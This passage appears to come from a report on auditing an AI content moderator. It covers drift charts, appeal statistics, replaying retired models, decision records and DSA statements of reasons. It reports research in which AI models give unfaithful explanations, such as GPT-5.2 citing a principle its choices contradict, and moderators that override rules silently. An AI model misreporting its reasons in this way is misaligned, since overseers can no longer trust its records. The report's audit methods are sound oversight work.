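| 1 | 5.05% | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.10% | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 5.15% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 5.20% | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 5.25% | 1.62 | 2.54 |
| 6 | 5.30% | 1.95 | 3.99 |
| 7 | 5.35% | 2.27 | 5.76 |

The cumulative sum falls just short of the threshold in month 6 and passes it in month 7, when the moderator is making 70 more overrides a month than at the start. Real rates won't follow the trend exactly, so either alarm may sound earlier or later. The chance that an alarm has sounded by the end of month 7 is about 45 percent for the simple alarm and at least 76 percent for the cumulative sum.

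The chart and the simple alarm will both occasionally go off when nothing has changed. By a formula in Bourazas's lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the average wait for a false alarm from this chart is 338 months. If the auditor runs a second chart for falling rates, the wait halves to 169 months, or 14 years. The simple alarm, which also covers both rises and falls, averages 370 months. A small part of the chart's speed therefore comes from tolerating more false alarms. Raising its threshold to 4.8 would make the two false-alarm rates about equal, and the sum in the table would still pass the threshold in month 7.

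False alarms will be more common in practice. An auditor who charts 20 kinds of post separately, in both directions, should expect one about every eight months. The formula also assumes that each month's deviation is independent of the last, but a war or an election can affect posts for half a year. In Bourazas's example, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 periods gave one every 38 when neighbouring periods were moderately correlated. An alarm is a reason to adjust for the mix of posts and replay the panel before suspecting the moderator.

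### A steady total

An alarm on the total number of overrides won't go off if two changes cancel out. For example, the total could stay the same over a year in which the moderator becomes stricter with reclaimed slurs and more lenient with everything else.

| | Matches | Overrides at the start | Overrides a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed uses | 7,000 | 870 (12.4%) | 740 (10.6%) |
| Other matches | 13,000 | 130 (1%) | 260 (2%) |
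| Total | 20,000 | 1,000 (5%) | 1,000 (5%) |

The platform's monthly report would show an override rate of 5 percent throughout. Meanwhile, 130 more people a month would lose posts in which they reclaimed a slur, and the moderator would spare twice as many other posts as before, some of them probably attacks. Both changes would be easy to see if each kind of post had its own chart, since the first change is nearly five standard errors for its kind of post and the second is more than eleven.

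### When the model that decided is gone

A user whose post the moderator removed in March may appeal in June, after the platform has switched models, and it may be unclear whether anyone can explain the decision. The essay *What is it like to be a Judge* uses this problem to argue against giving AI systems judicial authority. A human judge remains the same accountable person over time, with a conscience formed over decades, whereas a model may be retrained or replaced before the appeal is heard. Where a decision does irreversible harm, such as imprisonment, the law requires a mind that can answer for it, and the essay holds that no such mind persists in an AI system.

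Human judges also retire and die, and appeal courts normally work from the record and the written reasons without questioning the judge. A judge who is asked a year later may have forgotten the case or honestly misremember the reasons for the decision. A stored model version can decide the case again from the same information, with no memory of what happened since. Unlike with a judge, the auditor can also change a detail, for instance by deleting the mother's age from the post about the bus, and see whether the decision changes.

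This reply needs several conditions:

- The platform, or a company it relies on, still has the exact model version.
- The platform has kept the full prompt, including the policy, the discretion clause and any past decisions it contained.
- It has kept the post and its context as they were, such as the thread and the author's profile.
- It can run the model with the same settings and software, at the same numerical precision.

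A close decision can vary between runs of the same model, so an auditor who replays an old decision may have to report a rate, such as removal in 83 of 100 runs. Abraham and Bucknall point out that setting the temperature to zero does not keep the same version in service. Companies retire versions on their own schedules. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it for another 143 days. A platform that allows appeals for six months needs a version that will stay available for longer than that, or an open-weight model whose files it can store itself.

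None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model now in use is the one in a published evaluation. Replicate, which hosts models, comes closest because it identifies each version by a code computed from that version's contents and keeps old versions available.

With all this in place, an appeal reviewer can use a replay to investigate the decision, which resolves the practical half of the objection. The moral half remains, because a stored file can't regret a decision or suffer consequences for it. For a removed post, it seems enough to me that the platform takes responsibility for its moderator, as an employer does for its staff, and corrects the mistake. The essay's argument is much stronger for a prison sentence.

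### When change is improvement

A platform should hope for some change in overrides. Judges in common-law countries decide unforeseen cases one at a time, and later judges build on those decisions until a recognised exception exists. A moderator's overrides could develop in a similar way. Majumdar and colleagues similarly liken policy text in a prompt to civil law, which relies on written codes, and past decisions in a prompt to common law. One model, Gemini 3.5, did about equally well with either, but the past decisions cost 2.7 times as much to use.

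A store of past overrides lacks most of what makes case law respectable, though. Courts publish their decisions with reasons, lawyers can argue that a new case is different, and a higher court can declare an old decision wrong. If a moderator merely copies its earlier overrides, users can't read the resulting exception and nobody has approved it. Nobody at the exchange had chosen Claude Opus 4.8's stricter burden of proof, although it might be the better reading of the exchange's rules.

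Someone therefore has to notice the pattern and decide whether to keep it. Suppose the hypothetical platform's overrides rise from 1,000 to 1,100 a month, and the auditor finds that the increase consists of posts quoting slurs from court proceedings. The moderator now leaves up 120 of the 200 such posts it sees each month. Reviewers compare the old and new decisions on a sample of these posts, without knowing which is which, and mostly prefer the new ones. The policy writers then add a written exception for accurate quotations from court proceedings.

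All 200 posts now stay up, including the 80 that the moderator used to remove, and users can read why. The posts no longer count as rule matches, so the override rate falls from 5.5 percent to 980 / 19,800, or 4.9 percent. An auditor who didn't know about the new exception might mistake that drop for drift, so the platform should record the date of the change, restart its charts from the new rate, and update the answers it expects from the panel.

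## What appeals reveal and what they miss

An auditor noticed that posts quoting court proceedings had raised the override rate, so the platform's reviewers looked at those decisions again. Users can also prompt a second look by appealing. Appeals can give an auditor useful evidence, because they take no extra work to collect and the person appealing often knows something about the post that the moderator didn't. But appealed decisions aren't a random sample, because users choose which ones to appeal.

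### Who can appeal what

A user who disagrees with a decision normally starts with the platform's own appeal process. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires most platforms to have one. People can use it if the platform acted against their post or account, or if they reported a post and the platform left it up. The platform must not decide these appeals by automated means alone.

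Two further routes lead outside the company.

| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | Authors and, in the EU, people who reported a post | The platform's own decisions | The platform can reverse itself |
| Oversight Board | Users who have exhausted Meta's process, and Meta itself | Decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, if the Board selects the case | Binds Meta, unless complying would break the law |
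| Out-of-court body under Article 21 of the DSA | Authors and people who reported a post, in the EU | Depends on the body | Doesn't bind the platform |

*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven certified out-of-court bodies, all currently free to users. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, decides whether six social media services followed their own rules, including any exceptions. It takes disputes about removed posts, posts left up and suspended accounts, but not hacked accounts or copyright. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September, handles disputes about illegal content instead.

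### How often appeals succeed

Published reversal rates are hard to compare because each body decides a different share of what it receives.

| Body and period | Received | Decided after looking at the content | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumblr, authors' appeals, January–June 2025 | 7,656, including 1,441 duplicates | 6,215 | 3,255 (52%) |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025–March 2026 | More than 24,000 | 2,907 | 1,714 (59%) |
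| Appeals Centre Europe, October 2025–September 2026 | 43,000 | Nearly 5,000 | 74% |
| Oversight Board, 2024 | 558,235 | 65 decisions | Not given |

The Tumblr figures come from *Report Appeals* by Automattic, which owns Tumblr, and they count a partly changed decision as a reversal. The first row for the Appeals Centre comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) and the second from EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The two periods overlap by six months.

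The rise from 59 to 74 percent doesn't show that platforms got worse, because the mix of disputes also changed. The Centre began taking disputes about scams in December 2025 and found that platforms had wrongly left up 86 percent of more than 1,000 reported scams. Without the scam disputes, the rate would still be about 71 percent, so they explain only part of the rise. The mix of other disputes may also have changed, because a few organisations can bring a large share of them.

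In the earlier period, for example, the Centre reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70 percent. It reviewed only 77 removals for hate speech and overturned 45 percent. These rates don't show that platforms err more often by leaving hate speech up. Three civil society organisations concerned with hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes the Centre reviewed, and they presumably reported posts they thought were clear violations. The Centre overturned 68 percent of the decisions they disputed. Without those disputes, its overall overturn rate would have been about 54 percent instead of 59.

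The Oversight Board's selection is far narrower. According to its *2024 Annual Report*, the Board issued about one decision for every 8,600 appeals it received that year. Of the 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta changes its mind about a post after the Board has selected the case. An overturn rate that included them would count nearly half of the decisions as reversals by definition. Selection also limits what can be learned from the Board's first five rulings. Axios' *Facebook Oversight Board overturns 4 of its 5 first cases* (2021) reported that the Board had picked them from 20,000 submissions, so the four reversals are almost no evidence about the other 19,995.

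### When the platform sends nothing

The Appeals Centre made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, but it saw the content in only 2,907 of them. In the other 7,378, or 72 percent, the platform didn't send the content within 30 days and the Centre decided for the user by default. If one counts these as wins for users, they won 88 percent of their disputes:

(1,714 + 7,378) / 10,285 = 88 percent

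A default decision is not evidence that the moderator was wrong, because nobody outside the platform looked at the post. If the platforms had sent the posts in all 7,378 default cases, the Centre might have upheld all of the platforms' decisions or none of them. The share of all 10,285 disputes that users deserved to win could therefore be anything from 17 to 88 percent. The 59 percent figure is a good estimate of that share only if the missing cases resemble the ones the Centre saw, and they are plainly different kinds of cases.

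| Dispute about | Defaults | Reviewed | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post left up | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| A post removed | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A suspended account | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

When a platform sends nothing about a post it left up, the Centre can often open the link and judge the post anyway. It can't do this for a removed post or a closed account. Platforms could in principle send content only in the cases they expect to win, which might help explain the low figure for accounts. The Centre doesn't accuse them of this, but it reports that in some cases they say they can't find the content even though the user has supplied everything needed to identify it.

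A successful appeal may also change nothing. The Centre has told platforms of more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three organisations, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, examines five problem areas, including the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions.

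### What 380 appeals say about 19,000 removals

The hypothetical platform has none of these complications. Its moderator removes 19,000 posts a month under the slur rule. Authors appeal 2 percent of the removals, and human reviewers reverse 30 percent of those:

appeals = 0.02 × 19,000 = 380

reversals = 0.30 × 380 = 114

reversals as a share of removals = 114 / 19,000 = 0.6 percent

Neither the 0.6 percent nor the 30 percent is the error rate, though a platform that wants to look good will publish the first and its critics will quote the second. Even if the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the same 380 appeals could come from a moderator that hardly ever removes a post wrongly or from one that does so a fifth of the time.

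| | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 120 (0.6%) | 3,800 (20%) |
| Wrongful removals that authors appeal | 114 (95%) | 114 (3%) |
| Rightful removals | 18,880 | 15,200 |
| Rightful removals that authors appeal | 266 (1.4%) | 266 (1.8%) |
| All appeals | 380 | 380 |
| Reversals | 114 (30%) | 114 (30%) |

The appeals look the same because 95 percent of wronged users appeal in the first case and only 3 percent in the second. If *a* is the share of wrongful removals that authors appeal, then

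error rate = 0.6 percent / *a*

The platform knows the 0.6 percent but not *a*. If it knows nothing about the removals that weren't appealed, the error rate could be as low as 0.6 percent, or as high as 98.6 percent if the 266 removals upheld on appeal were the only correct ones. The top of that range is implausible, but ruling it out requires knowledge about the moderator that the appeals don't provide.

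The same formula makes trends in appeals hard to interpret. If the platform makes its appeal button more prominent and twice as many wronged users appeal, reversals will double to 228 without any change in the moderator's decisions.

### Who appeals

People's willingness to appeal depends on whether they know how, how much effort it takes and whether they expect it to work. According to the Oversight Board's annual report, a third of its cases in 2024 came from the United States and Canada, 3 percent from sub-Saharan Africa, and 7 percent from Central and South Asia, which includes India, the country with the most Facebook users. Fewer people in the latter two regions had probably heard of the Board or thought it worth writing to, though Meta may also have made fewer contested decisions there.

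Most people who appeal to Meta also never take their case to the Oversight Board. Meta received more than 7 million appeals in February 2024 from people whose posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules, according to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. The Board received fewer than 600,000 appeals that whole year, across all of Meta's rules. Some people must have won their appeals to Meta and had no reason to continue. Those who lost and stopped there may have accepted the decision or just been tired of arguing.

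An appeal process doesn't necessarily make people feel better treated. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios ran a large online experiment in which people contested automated moderation decisions through different kinds of appeal. None of the designs made the decisions seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. In their appeals, people objected to the decision, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. People with such objections may well not bother to appeal, so an auditor shouldn't assume that users who don't appeal accept the decision.

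Fees also change the mix of appeals. Sullivan and colleagues describe a laboratory game that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019, in which an outside body could overrule a platform's decisions. The platform's decisions became more accurate, but complainants paid a fee that they got back only if they won. The final DSA made outside decisions non-binding and the fee optional, and competition between the bodies has driven the fee to zero. Hungary's body charged about 10 euros until March 2026.

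Sullivan and colleagues think making disputes free has increased their number at the expense of quality, and they want empirical research on this soon. They prefer a fee, which is not surprising because they have convened a group of platforms, and platforms pay for these disputes. A fee would matter to an auditor because it would discourage people who doubt their case, which would probably raise the overturn rate even if the platform's moderation stayed the same. It would also discourage people with valid complaints who can't afford it.

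### The overrides that nobody contests

Overrides make the selection in appeals worse, because users have reason to appeal only the decisions that go against them. If the moderator refuses an exception to the woman on the bus, her child loses a post and can appeal, but if it wrongly grants one to the author who cheered the abuse of a neighbour, that author is pleased and won't report the mistake.

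The people who could object, those who reported the post, may not know that an exception was involved, since a platform can tell them only that it took no action. Someone who reports a slur and isn't told about an exception can't argue that the post fails to meet its conditions. After the Sri Lanka case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to notify people who report such posts, but Meta refused. The Board has also asked Meta to list the exceptions to its rules in one section of the Community Standards. In the first half of 2025, Meta reported that it was still assessing whether this was feasible.

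Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* shows how rarely people who report content on Tumblr appeal. In the second half of 2025, the site received 153 appeals labelled as coming from these users, but 144 didn't concern a past report. Of the other nine, one succeeded. Authors on Tumblr had made 6,215 appeals in the first half of the year, not counting duplicates.

On the hypothetical platform, reviewers disagreed with 380 of the moderator's 1,000 overrides. (That this equals the number of appeals is a coincidence.) Suppose somebody had reported one in ten of those 380 posts, and people who report posts appeal as often as authors do:

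appeals against bad overrides = 380 × 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.8 a month

Each month, the platform would see 114 successful appeals about exceptions the moderator should have made, but fewer than one appeal about exceptions it shouldn't have made. All 19,000 removed posts contain a listed slur, so a reviewer who restores one is granting an exception that the moderator refused.

A platform that learns from its appeals will therefore learn mostly to be more lenient, because every successful appeal by an author identifies a post it should have left up, and it gets almost no feedback about posts it should have removed. This is a particular risk if the platform trains its next moderator on appeal decisions, as Meta reportedly did with some of its models.

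Strict overrides, in which the moderator removes a post that no rule forbids, are an exception to this pattern. The author has a reason to appeal and can point out that the post broke no rule. Appeals should reveal these overrides about as well as they reveal other wrongful removals.

The European figures suggest that the imbalance isn't inevitable. In 39 percent of the eligible disputes that Appeals Centre Europe received, people wanted a platform to take a post down, compared with 16 percent in which they wanted their own post back. Many of the requests to take posts down came from organisations that bring disputes in bulk and collect the results as evidence. These organisations can show that a platform leaves up a certain kind of hate speech, but they can't know whether it missed the posts, misread them or made an exception unless the platform tells them.

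### Meta's closed accounts

In 2026, people who lost their Facebook and Instagram accounts complained that no human would look at their appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several cases that the New York Times reported. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English online from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, saying they had broken its fraud rules. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't ask for another review.

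Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then banned them for alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

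Meta replied that its new AI tools make fewer mistakes than its staff, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. That fairly answers the charge that the new tools ban people wrongly, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed, since an appeal should catch a wrongful ban whichever tool imposed it.

These cases can't show how common wrongful bans are. Journalists look for striking stories, and a petition counts people who are unhappy about bans rather than bans that were wrong. The cases do show that a wronged user can go through the whole internal process without success, so some of the bans that Meta upholds on appeal are errors. The calculation for the hypothetical platform assumed that reviewers decide every appeal correctly. If they wrongly rejected 50 of the 266 appeals that failed, the platform would have made at least 164 wrongful removals,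 not 114.

Outside review has helped these users little so far. The Appeals Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions, and Meta sent it the content in fewer than 100. The Oversight Board can review suspensions, as it did with Donald Trump's in 2021, but it takes very few cases of any kind. According to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page, its ruling on an account banned for threatening a journalist raised concerns about due process. On 2 December 2026, the Board announced another case in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). It concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture.

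### Asking the same model again

Constantin reports that Meta planned for AI to handle appeals as well as the original decisions, but doesn't say whether the same model does both. This matters to an auditor because if a platform sends an appeal back to the model that made the decision, with the same prompt and the same post, the outcome shows only whether the model is consistent.

When the hypothetical platform replayed a month of posts, its moderator left up 400 of the 19,000 that it had removed the first time, or 2.1 percent. If authors appealed at random, the same model would reverse about 8 of their 380 appeals. But authors of borderline posts probably appeal more often. The replay results would fit a moderator that had removed 800 posts on what amounted to a coin toss. If authors of 228 of those posts appealed, and nobody else's appeal succeeded, the expected number of reversals would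 be

228 × 0.5 = 114

This equals the human reviewers' 30 percent overturn rate. The platform could publish that figure as proof that its appeals work, even though the model had corrected nothing and had only made another random decision. Anyone who could appeal three times would have a 7 in 8 chance of getting such a post back, so the system would favor people who keep appealing.

Appeals can correct some random errors, but a model that consistently makes the same mistake will repeat it on appeal. For example, if the moderator removes all posts that quote slurs in song lyrics because it treats the quotes as endorsement, it will also reject every appeal against those removals. The overturn rate for lyrics will then be zero, the same as if every removal had been correct.

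New information can make an appeal more than a repeat of the first review. Among the people who appealed to Meta over hateful conduct in February 2024, 80 percent used the option to add context, such as that they had posted something to condemn it. If an author explains that she belongs to the group a slur refers to, even the same model may rightly change its answer. An auditor should therefore check what the moderator could have known before counting such a reversal as a mistake in the original decision. The remedy may be to give the moderator more context from the start, but the platform also has to guard against authors who invent context.

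A different model would be more independent, but perhaps not by much, since all six models that Arbel and Hoffman tested missed the same five contracts. The digital rights group EFF recommends that human moderators decide appeals promptly and that users be able to explain the context. Moderators who see the model's verdict first may defer to it, so the platform could hide the verdict until they have decided.

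Independent review of appeals matters beyond the individual case. If a model decides appeals and the platform trains new models on those decisions, that model's mistakes can pass from one version to the next without any person having agreed with them.

### How an auditor should use appeals

Appeals are best at showing that a type of error exists. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have judged to break its rules, and software removes every copy. When a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, the software removed the posts of everyone who shared it. The Oversight Board urged Meta to reassess banked images when many users appeal successfully, and Meta has since built a system that detects spikes in successful appeals.

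The hypothetical platform can do the same with overrides. If 40 of its 114 reversals are of posts quoting song lyrics, the auditor should look for more lyrics among the 18,620 removals that nobody appealed, to find out how many people the problem affected.

Appeals also produce reasoned decisions on hard cases. The Oversight Board's 2026 decision *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* concerns two videos of sexual harassment on public transport, in India and Brazil. The Board concluded that Meta should expand its exceptions for posts that raise awareness of abuse and give reviewers clearer guidance on such posts. In an earlier case, it decided that an Iranian protest slogan, which can translate as "death to Khamenei", was political rhetoric and not a threat. That appeal led Meta to allow the slogan during the protests for thousands of people who had never appealed, and Instagram posts containing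 it rose by 29 percent on the same accounts, pages and groups.

A platform can add cases like these to its fixed case panel, along with the reasons, and check whether the moderator follows those reasons. The platform should also add some wrongly granted overrides. Appeals will supply very few of these, so reviewers have to find them in the log.

The most obvious purpose of an appeal is to correct a mistake for the person it affected, which a platform can do without statistics. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude that complied with Meta's rules, and Meta restored it in March. The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average to decide. That may be acceptable for a photograph, but someone trying to find witnesses to an attack on a bus needs an answer within hours.

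To learn how often its moderator is wrong, a platform also has to check a random sample of decisions, including the ones nobody complained about. It can then estimate *a* by comparing the wrongful removals in the sample with those that authors appealed. For example, if reviewers find that 2 percent of removals are wrong, *a* is 0.6 / 2, or 30 percent, and about seven in ten wronged users never get their posts back.

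## Records, stated reasons and sampling in an audit

To judge the removal of a post drawn from a random sample, a reviewer needs the post, the rules that applied that day, the exceptions the moderator could have made, and the information the moderator had about the author. If the platform didn't store all of these, she has to guess, and the audit's results will reflect her guesses as well as the moderator's mistakes.

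### What to store for each decision

| What to store | Who writes it | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| The post, its thread and the author's profile as they were | Platform's software | Judging the decision, and replaying it after the author deletes or edits the post |
| Version of the policy, the discretion clause and the full prompt | Platform's software | Knowing which exceptions the moderator could make |
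| Model version and settings | Platform's software | Replaying the decision and tracing drift |
| Textual result: what the rules require without the clause, and which words in the post trigger them | Moderator | Telling an override from "no violation" |
| Whether the moderator overrode that result | Moderator | Calculating the override rate |
| Condition of the clause it relied on | Moderator | Finding which kinds of exception go wrong |
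| Reason, in a sentence about this post | Moderator | Testing whether the reason affected the decision |

The platform's software should write the top three rows because a model may be unable to identify its own version. The moderator's own entries are harder to trust. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, points out that checking a record alone can't prove it true, since a false record can have exactly the same form. An auditor has to compare the record with something the moderator doesn't control, such as the stored post.

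Automatic checks of a record can miss even empty answers. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records, each with one defect, and ran a standard check of their structure. The check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record with blank entries for the rule, its scope and the way to challenge the decision. Brandes chose the defects, so the counts don't show how common bad records are. But a platform that only requires a reason for each override may receive "context considered" as the reason for 1,000 overrides a month.

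### Writing down the textual result first

The hypothetical platform could require its moderator to fill in the record in this order:

1. Which rule does the post match, and which words match it?
2. What does the rule require, leaving the discretion clause aside?
3. Does the moderator follow that result or override it?
4. If it overrides, which condition of the clause applies, and why?

Each part of a language model's answer depends on what it has already written. Suppose a post contains a listed slur because its author is reporting abuse. If the moderator first writes that the post contains the slur and that the rule requires removal, it can leave the post up only by recording an override or contradicting itself. If it skips those steps, it could write "no violation, the author is reporting abuse" and leave no record that it overrode the rule.

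If the new form made the moderator record the 500 silent overrides in the earlier example, the recorded override rate would rise from 5 to 7.3 percent. The increase wouldn't be drift, because the same posts would stay up.

Some silent overrides would remain. The moderator can still interpret a rule about posts that "contain" certain words as excluding quotations. Auditors can find those posts with a text search, but they cannot search for every post that "attacks" someone. The form also controls only the order in which the model writes, and the model's calculations may already make one decision more likely before it writes anything.

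For vague rules, the platform can ask the model how the written rule applies in a separate request that omits the discretion clause, then compare the two answers. This won't detect a model that reads the rule too generously both times.

### How federal judges record their exceptions

US federal judges already work in this order. They enter the guideline range on the U.S. Courts' *Statement of Reasons* (2025) form before considering any exception, then tick whether the sentence is within, below or above it. A judge who goes outside the range must also tick reasons from a list that includes remorse, family ties and the effect on the victim. One box is for disagreement with the guidelines' policy and another is for anything not listed, and a judge who ticks either must specify.

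Under the U.S. Code (2020), the judge must also state the reasons in open court when passing sentence. This is a useful safeguard because the judge may sign the form on a later day, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Completing the SOR Form* (2025). Reasons written afterwards may be accurate, but a reader can't easily tell them from excuses. A moderator should therefore give its reason in the same response as its decision.

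*Where Procedure Meets Substance* explains that appeal courts consider whether a criminal sentence was reasonable only if the procedure behind it was sound. Failing to adequately explain a sentence outside the guideline range is a procedural error in itself. A platform could likewise treat an override with no usable reason as a fault, even if the post deserved to stay up.

The reason codes have worked less well. In fiscal year 2025, judges gave 99,724 reasons for 17,687 variances below the guideline range, or between five and six each on average. The table uses counts from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*, on the assumption that each case counts only once under each reason.

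| Reason | Share of downward variances | Share of upward variances |
|---|---|---|
| History and characteristics of the defendant | 68% | 64% |
| Seriousness of the offence, respect for the law, just punishment | 46% | 84% |
| Deterrence | 40% | 73% |
| Family ties | 25% | 12% |
| Age | 19% | 3% |

The most common reason judges give for a shorter sentence is a phrase from the statute that fits any defendant. It is almost as common among longer sentences, so it explains very little on its own. Judges can also tick something more specific, such as age, so a form that includes the phrase may still explain the sentence. But in 1,014 of the downward variances, the Commission couldn't determine some of the reasons from the paperwork.

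Judges have also favoured variances, which are more open-ended, over departures, which relied on grounds in the guidelines manual. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 simplification summary chart* (2025) says that departures became much less frequent after *Booker*. In the 2025 fiscal year, judges sentenced below the guideline range without a prosecution request in 933 departures and 11,349 variances. If a discretion clause lists three specific conditions and then adds "or for any other good reason", a platform should expect heavy use of the last one.

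For the slur rule, codes such as "reports abuse", "quotes a source" and "reclaimed use" would be more informative than "context". The auditor can test a code by checking how often it also fits the removed posts. If "context" describes 90 percent of the overrides and 90 percent of the removals, it can't explain why the moderator treated them differently.

Removals need reasons as well. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, criticised a box on an earlier sentencing form for inviting judges to choose a sentence within the guideline range simply because they saw no reason to depart from it. The current form has no such box. A moderator that writes "no exception applies" 19,000 times has the same problem. It would be better to name the condition that failed, such as "the author endorses the insult".

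US prosecutors can appeal a sentence they consider too lenient, so they have a reason to read the judge's explanation. The precedent has an important limit, because nobody has a similar role when a moderator wrongly leaves up a post.

### What European platforms have to explain

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when a platform removes or demotes a post or suspends an account. The statement must give the facts the platform relied on, the rule, why the post breaks it, any use of automation, and how to contest the decision (Council of the European Union, 2022).

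| | US sentencing form | Article 17 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Required for | Every felony and serious misdemeanour sentence | Restrictions on posts, accounts and payments |
| Result without the exception | The judge enters it before the sentence | Not a separate entry |
| Lenient exceptions | The judge must explain them | The platform need not explain them |
| Who can read it | Not for public disclosure | The affected user, with a version in a public database |

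The hypothetical platform would not have to issue an Article 17 statement for any of its 1,000 overrides, because they leave posts up. If someone had reported one of the posts as illegal, the platform would have to tell that person its decision and how to contest it, but Article 16 doesn't explicitly require the platform to say that it made an exception.

A platform that removes a post has to cite a ground and explain why the post is incompatible with it, which is difficult if the post complies with every rule. A published clause that gives the moderator discretion to remove posts might serve as the ground, but a secret one probably could not.

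Outsiders can search the statements in a public database, but it leaves out the moderated content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements from eight large platforms and noted that platforms needn't report the language of a post. A researcher therefore can't use the database to find out whether a platform makes fewer exceptions in Greek than in Swedish.

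The statements are often vague. Brandes examined 25 of them from 25 platforms in November 2026 and found that 18, or 24 on a stricter reading, had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, so this is a small and fairly rough test. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) similarly concludes that the reporting tools let platforms comply formally while giving only minimal or vague details.

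### Is the stated reason the real one?

An AI moderator may give a specific reason that had nothing to do with its decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness of explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted what it would decide in a similar case that differed in one or two details. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation is faithful, it should make the predictions better:

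gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictions are right 80 percent of the time without explanations and 84 percent with them, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20 percent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same decision by other models, even stronger ones. Auditors therefore have good reason to collect a moderator's explanations.

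But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. The principle applied equally to both versions, so it can't have been the whole reason.

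Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the most relevant facts, so most misleading explanations probably didn't come from the kind of hidden bias that example suggests. When the models predicted income, changes to education and occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes to sex, race and age made almost no difference. The cases came from medical, business and ethical datasets, and the models have newer successors, so the percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a moderator.

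### Taking the reason out of the post

An auditor can test a stated reason by removing it from the case. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) did this with models that sort alerts about possible money laundering. It removed evidence that the model had cited and checked whether the model's output changed appropriately. The score was 0.57 for a system that only retrieved documents and 0.76 for one that also checked its explanations against altered cases.

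*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the reverse test, in which researchers add a detail and, if the decision changes, check whether the explanation mentions it. In its example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the added word is "secretly". If the model then judges Jordan differently but doesn't mention the secrecy, its explanation has left out something that affected the judgment.

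Suppose the moderator leaves up the post about the bus, and its stated reason is that the author is reporting someone else's insult. The auditor suspects the real reason is sympathy for the mother.

| Version of the post | If reporting is the real reason | If sympathy is the real reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A man on the bus called my mother a [slur] this morning. She is 71 and now she won't go out." | Stays up | Stays up |
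| "My neighbour is a [slur]. She is 71 and now she won't go out." | Comes down | Stays up |
| "A man on the bus called my mother a [slur] this morning." | Stays up | Comes down |

The auditor should replay each version perhaps 20 times, because a single changed decision could be noise. If the first version stays up in 19 of 20 replays, the second in 2 and the third in 18, the stated reason is probably the real one.

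The test can mislead when either reason would be enough by itself, because the post would stay up after each edit and the auditor might conclude that neither detail mattered. Removing both details at once would reveal the mistake. Edits can also change more than the auditor intends. The second version, for example, insults a neighbour instead of quoting an insult to a mother. Mayne and colleagues avoided artificial edits by comparing similar real cases, and a platform with 20,000 matches a month can often do the same.

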